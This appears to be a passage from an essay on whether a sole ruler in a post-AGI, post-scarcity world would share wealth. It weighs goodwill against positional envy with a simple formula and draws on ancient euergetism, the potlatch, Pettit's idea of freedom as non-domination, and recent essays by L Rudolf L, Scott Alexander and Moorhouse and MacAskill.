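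Once g is above b, the formula implies that the ruler would choose to leave other people a fraction (g − b)/(1 + g) of total wealth, rather than a fixed level of comfort. With a g of 0.2 and a b of 0.1, that fraction is a twelfth. In the example, people would have about 8,300 units each, and a thousand times more if total wealth grew a thousandfold.

The formula has a much worse implication if b is greater than g, because the ruler would then be happier each time everyone else's consumption was halved, however little they had left. Such a ruler would be like the rich whom Rousseau described, who need other people to be wretched.

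Anderson and Hildreth's online survey bears on this balance, because people's choices between two groups show how much they mind others doing well, minus any pleasure they take in it. If b is the weight a person puts on comparison and g the weight on goodwill, the degree of positionality γ equals (b − g)/(1 + b). The survey's average γ of about 0.5 therefore suggests that comparison outweighed goodwill for most people who answered. But the survey asked about respect within a group of equals, and people may feel quite differently about the comfort of strangers far below them. Solnick and Hemenway found people less competitive about health and safety, so the same ruler could have a g above b for medicine and below it for palaces. Such a ruler could cure everyone while limiting who could live in a palace, as sumptuary laws limited who could wear silk.

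### Reasons the gap might not matter to the ruler

The ratio form treats every fall by the same proportion as equally bad, so it counts going from 10^15 times the average to 90 billion times as just as painful as going from 100,000 times to 9 times. That is hard to believe, because people would notice having come down to nine times their neighbours' wealth but can't picture the difference between 90 billion and a million billion. If a ruler stopped noticing multiples above a million, the gift in the example would not lower the ruler's standing at all, and a g of about 0.01 would again be enough. Nobody has studied people this far ahead, so the idea that a ruler would stop noticing is a guess, though a reasonable one.

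A ruler might also gain standing by giving. Rich citizens of ancient Greek and Roman cities paid for baths, festivals and emergency grain. Historians call this practice euergetism, from the Greek title for a benefactor. The best-known account is Paul Veyne's *Le pain et le cirque* (1976). According to Domingo Gygax and Zuiderhoek, in *Benefactors and the Polis, a Long-Term Perspective*, Veyne thought that the gifts expressed the superiority of the rich and their social distance from other citizens, and that givers got a particular psychological satisfaction from them. Rogers (1993), in *The Gift and Society in Roman Asia*, notes that in Veyne's account the benefits went to everyone.

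Opramoas, a magnate in second-century Lycia, now part of southern Turkey, offered to pay for the schooling of all the citizens' children in the city of Xanthus, including girls. He also paid for poor people's funerals and their daughters' dowries. A very long inscription on the walls of his tomb records his activities. Someone who wants to gain standing through such gifts has no reason to keep people poor, except perhaps to make sure they need the help.

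But ancient benefactors had to bargain with the people they gave to. In AD 103 Gaius Vibius Salutaris offered the city of Ephesus a fund to pay for, among other things, regular processions of statues through the streets. By the time the city approved the final version the following year, two groups missing from his original list had won a place in the processions. Rogers also describes a foundation of AD 124 at Oenoanda, in Lycia, where the citizens' assembly made the final decision on whether to accept the donor's terms. *Benefactors and the polis* (2022), a review of a recent book on the subject, goes further and argues that public goods in Greek cities came from semi-compulsory contributions, not private generosity. On this view the rich gave partly because the city could make them, and gave extra to stand out from each other. If so, ancient cities are weak evidence that a ruler whom nobody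 could pressure would give in order to stand alone at the top.

Gifts can also humble the people who receive them. On the north-west coast of North America, chiefs confirmed their rank by giving away blankets, canoes and sheets of copper at feasts called potlatches. By some accounts, a rival chief who could not later match the gifts lost face. *The Gift* (1925), by the anthropologist Marcel Mauss, draws on the potlatch to argue that a gift the receiver does not repay makes the receiver inferior. If a ruler gave ten billion people 10,000 units each, they could never repay him, which could be part of the attraction if he wanted rank.

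In the formula, the standing a ruler gains from giving works like extra goodwill. If it is worth h for each unit rise in ln m, the ruler gives when g + h is above b, ignoring the expense. Unlike goodwill, which a ruler can satisfy however people become rich, standing depends on their knowing whom to thank. A ruler moved mainly by standing would therefore rather hand out goods every year than give people machines once, and might resent anyone else who offered to help.

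### Reasons a ruler might still hold people back

Wealth can make people independent as well as comfortable, which the example left out and which past rulers have had reason to regret. L Rudolf L's *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (2024) argues that states have treated people unusually well since the industrial revolution because strong states needed skilled workers, a prosperous middle class and free scientists. Scott Alexander's reply in Astral Codex Ten, *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, adds that such people eventually become strong enough to insist on democracy, and then use their votes to claim part of the wealth. A ruler who knew this history would see the risk in letting subjects grow rich. Obedient machines would remove the reason to take that risk, because the ruler would no longer need prosperous subjects to be strong.

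How independent wealth makes people depends on what they own. Someone with a large house, a garden and good doctors is no threat to a ruler, but someone who owns factories that could make armed machines might be. So a ruler who feared independence, like one who enjoyed control, might let people consume 10,000 units a year but not own the machines that produce them. People would then be rich only as long as the ruler allowed it, just as a diplomat's family lives in a fine house only as long as the posting lasts.

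People's share of ownership can also grow. In the example, they end up with a tenth of everything and the ruler with nine tenths. If their holdings then grew 2 per cent a year faster than the ruler's, they would own as much as the ruler after about 110 years. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill point out that people who save more can control a growing share of the world's resources without persuading or forcing anyone. Alexander imagines a short period in which money grows a thousandfold in a year. Someone who invested half of a $50,000 basic income would then have $25 million, while a friend who spent it all would have only the next payment. A ruler who expected to rule for centuries would have to think about this, and could keep the lead by limiting what people may invest.

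A ruler may also care about owning everything, and would then count any gift as a loss. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a multi-millionaire who wants every known Roman coin that bears Julius Caesar's portrait. This collector minds each missing coin, even if its owner lives modestly and never boasts of it. A ruler who felt that way about land or stars would mind giving away a tenth of them. But keeping people at a fixed level of comfort takes a smaller share of the ruler's wealth as that wealth grows. A ruler with 10^18 units could give everyone 10,000 and keep 99.99 per cent, whereas giving away a tenth would mean 10 million each. This ruler would probably make people comfortable and then hold them at that level, so their share of the world would shrink as the ruler's grew.

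The rank form is also less harmless if there are several rulers. Suppose two joint rulers have 10^15 units each and care only about which of them is richer. If one gives away a tenth, he drops to second place, so neither will give unless the other does. They could solve this by agreeing to give the same amount, if each could see what the other had given. A sole ruler doesn't face this problem, and for this reason might be more generous than two.

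Other people's wealth would also make attendants more expensive, though a small court would still be affordable.

### Rich and subject to another's will

People could have everything in the example and still live at the ruler's mercy. The philosopher Philip Pettit, in *Republicanism* (1997), defines freedom as non-domination. One person dominates another if he can interfere at will in choices the other is in a position to make, without having to take the other's interests or opinions into account. Pettit's standard example is a slave with a kindly master. The slave can do what he likes only because the master lets him, and he has to be careful to stay in favour. He would be free if freedom meant only that nobody interferes, but he is not free by Pettit's definition.

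Domination, as Pettit describes it, is a power that a person can have without wanting to use it. A post-scarcity ruler who enjoyed solitude and never gave an order would still dominate everyone, since he could take away their houses whenever he chose. By Pettit's test, people are free if they can look each other in the eye without fear or deference. Someone whose 10,000 units the ruler could cancel would fail this test with the ruler, though not with the neighbours.

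Some philosophers think that this asks too much. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer argue that a master's power makes people less free only to the extent that he is likely to use it. Thomas Simpson objected in 2017 that nobody could ever be free in Pettit's sense, because enough of their fellow citizens could always join together and take away their rights. Simpson's objection has force against the ideal, but the difference in degree is still large, because millions of citizens would have to organise and agree before they could take anyone's house, while a ruler with obedient machines would only have to give an order.

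The more practical reply is that most people would accept the trade. Many poor families would probably give up political power if a ruler offered them ten thousand times their income in return. About nine in ten residents of the United Arab Emirates are foreigners, who have no vote and whose right to stay usually depends on an employer or a sponsor. Most came for the money. Many people also have little political power to give up. According to L Rudolf L, about 13 per cent of the world's population lives in liberal democracies and 27 per cent in closed autocracies.

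The reply is strong as a prediction of what people would choose but weaker as a defence of the arrangement, because migrants in the Emirates can go home if they are badly treated, and people under a single ruler of the whole world could not. The ruler also doesn't need to ask for the trade. The 10,000 units come out of the same stock whether or not the ruler can take them back, so a ruler who insists on that power has some reason other than saving resources.

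People who care only about their comfort also have a reason to want it secure. If there is a 1 per cent chance each year that the ruler or an heir withdraws what people have been given, the chance that they still have it is about 37 per cent after a century and 5 per cent after three. At 0.1 per cent a year, those chances rise to about 90 and 74 per cent. Even if a ruler loved people, keeping the power to ruin them would make their comfort depend on the choice of every successor.

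A ruler could give up that power and still be by far the richest person. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect very advanced AI to make unbreakable contracts possible, and one such contract could require the machines to protect everyone's property, even from the ruler. A ruler who only wanted to rank first could sign it without losing what he wanted, but one who wanted control could not. The desire to be first is therefore easier to reconcile with other people's freedom than the desire to decide what happens to them, and refusing to sign would be some evidence that a ruler wanted control.

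### What writers on the long-term future expect

The argument that abundance makes it easy to be generous assumes that b is zero and that private wants level off. In their essay for Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill accept part of this argument and expect a larger share of resources to go to altruistic ends than now. But they think most resources will go to whichever wants are slowest to be satisfied, and these may be selfish, such as a wish for ever more galaxies or ever more shrines to oneself. Such wants involve no comparison with others. The essay's one positional example, wanting more galaxy-sized art installations than a cosmic rival, fits the rank form, with the rival as the only person compared.

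Moorhouse and MacAskill also mention present-day billionaires, whose fortunes total about $16 trillion. A 5 per cent return would bring in $800 billion a year, and billionaires give away about $50 billion, or 6 per cent of that return. Moorhouse and MacAskill treat this as weak evidence that wealth does not make people much more generous. The figures are less discouraging about whether everyone else could be rich. Billionaires' annual giving is about 0.3 per cent of their wealth. A ruler with 10^18 units who gave ordinary people that share each year could raise all ten billion to 10,000 units in under two weeks. A ruler with 10^15 would need about thirty years. However, billionaires today give partly for tax relief or a good name, and their gifts seldom make the recipients anywhere near as rich as the givers.

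Moorhouse and MacAskill are pessimistic about self-interest because they ask whether the future would achieve most of the value it possibly could, which is a very high standard. They think a self-interested world could be far better than today's and still fall well short of that standard. People might, for instance, create digital servants with bad lives because it suited them. Moorhouse and MacAskill put more hope in trade between groups with different values, where a minority who cared about digital minds could offer an indifferent majority something in return for treating those minds well. This works less well if power is concentrated, because fewer views would be represented among the powerful, and under a single ruler nobody else would have anything to offer.

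L Rudolf L expects enough wealth for everyone but worries about a society that never changes. By the essay's calculation, if American billionaires spent 1 per cent of their wealth on foreigners, that wealth would have to double 16 times before they could give everyone on Earth the equivalent of $500,000. That would not take long if the economy doubled every few months. L Rudolf L fears that people will have no leverage over whoever owns the machines and no way to rise by their own work. Indifference and competition between states would be enough to leave them with nothing, even if no ruler resented their gains. The rank form best describes what ordinary people would lose, because they could be comfortable and still know that their place in the order would never change.

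Readers of the essay disagreed about what people would want once they were comfortable. One argued that abundance would mostly satisfy selfish wants, apart from positional ones, and another asked what anyone could do with a whole planet that they couldn't do with half. Both assume that satisfaction approaches a limit as people get richer. A third reader assumed that it grows with the logarithm of income. If a dollar a day gives a satisfaction of 0, a thousand dollars a day gives about 7 and a galaxy worth 10^30 dollars a day gives 69. Doubling either income adds 0.69, so the galaxy's owner would still want more. Another reader replied that the second half of the planet might let its owner live twice as long. None of these arguments relies on comparison with other people. Rudolf's answer added wishes that depend on such comparison, including the wish to rank above others and the wish that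 ranks not be fixed for good.

In Astral Codex Ten's reply, Alexander supposes that people compare themselves only with those they meet. The galaxy has 400 billion stars and there are only about 3,000 billionaires, so he imagines the very rich settling on worlds of their own while everyone else lives among people with similar incomes. Or each billionaire might become the immortal god-king of a planet and compete for subjects by offering a better life. Most subjects would never meet their king. Any of the preference forms would then do little harm, because people would compare themselves with their neighbours' average. This fits the evidence that local rank matters most to people. But the god-kings treat their subjects well because the subjects can leave for another planet, and under a sole ruler of all the planets they would have no other ruler to move to.

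Alexander returned to the subject in Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, which makes fun of people in Silicon Valley who fear ending up in a permanent underclass. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has pledged to give 10 per cent of his wealth to the less fortunate, so Alexander jokes that the worst these people can expect is a habitable moon in one of Amodei's galaxies. He thinks it would be foolish to spend these years trying to own a moon 20 per cent bigger than other people's, when future historians will honour those who helped. His advice would replace a contest over possessions with one over prestige. It assumes that the owners of galaxies have more goodwill than dislike of other people's gains. If they do, a tenth is plenty. Whether the people on the moons would be free as well as rich depends on whether the owner of the galaxy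 could take a moon back.
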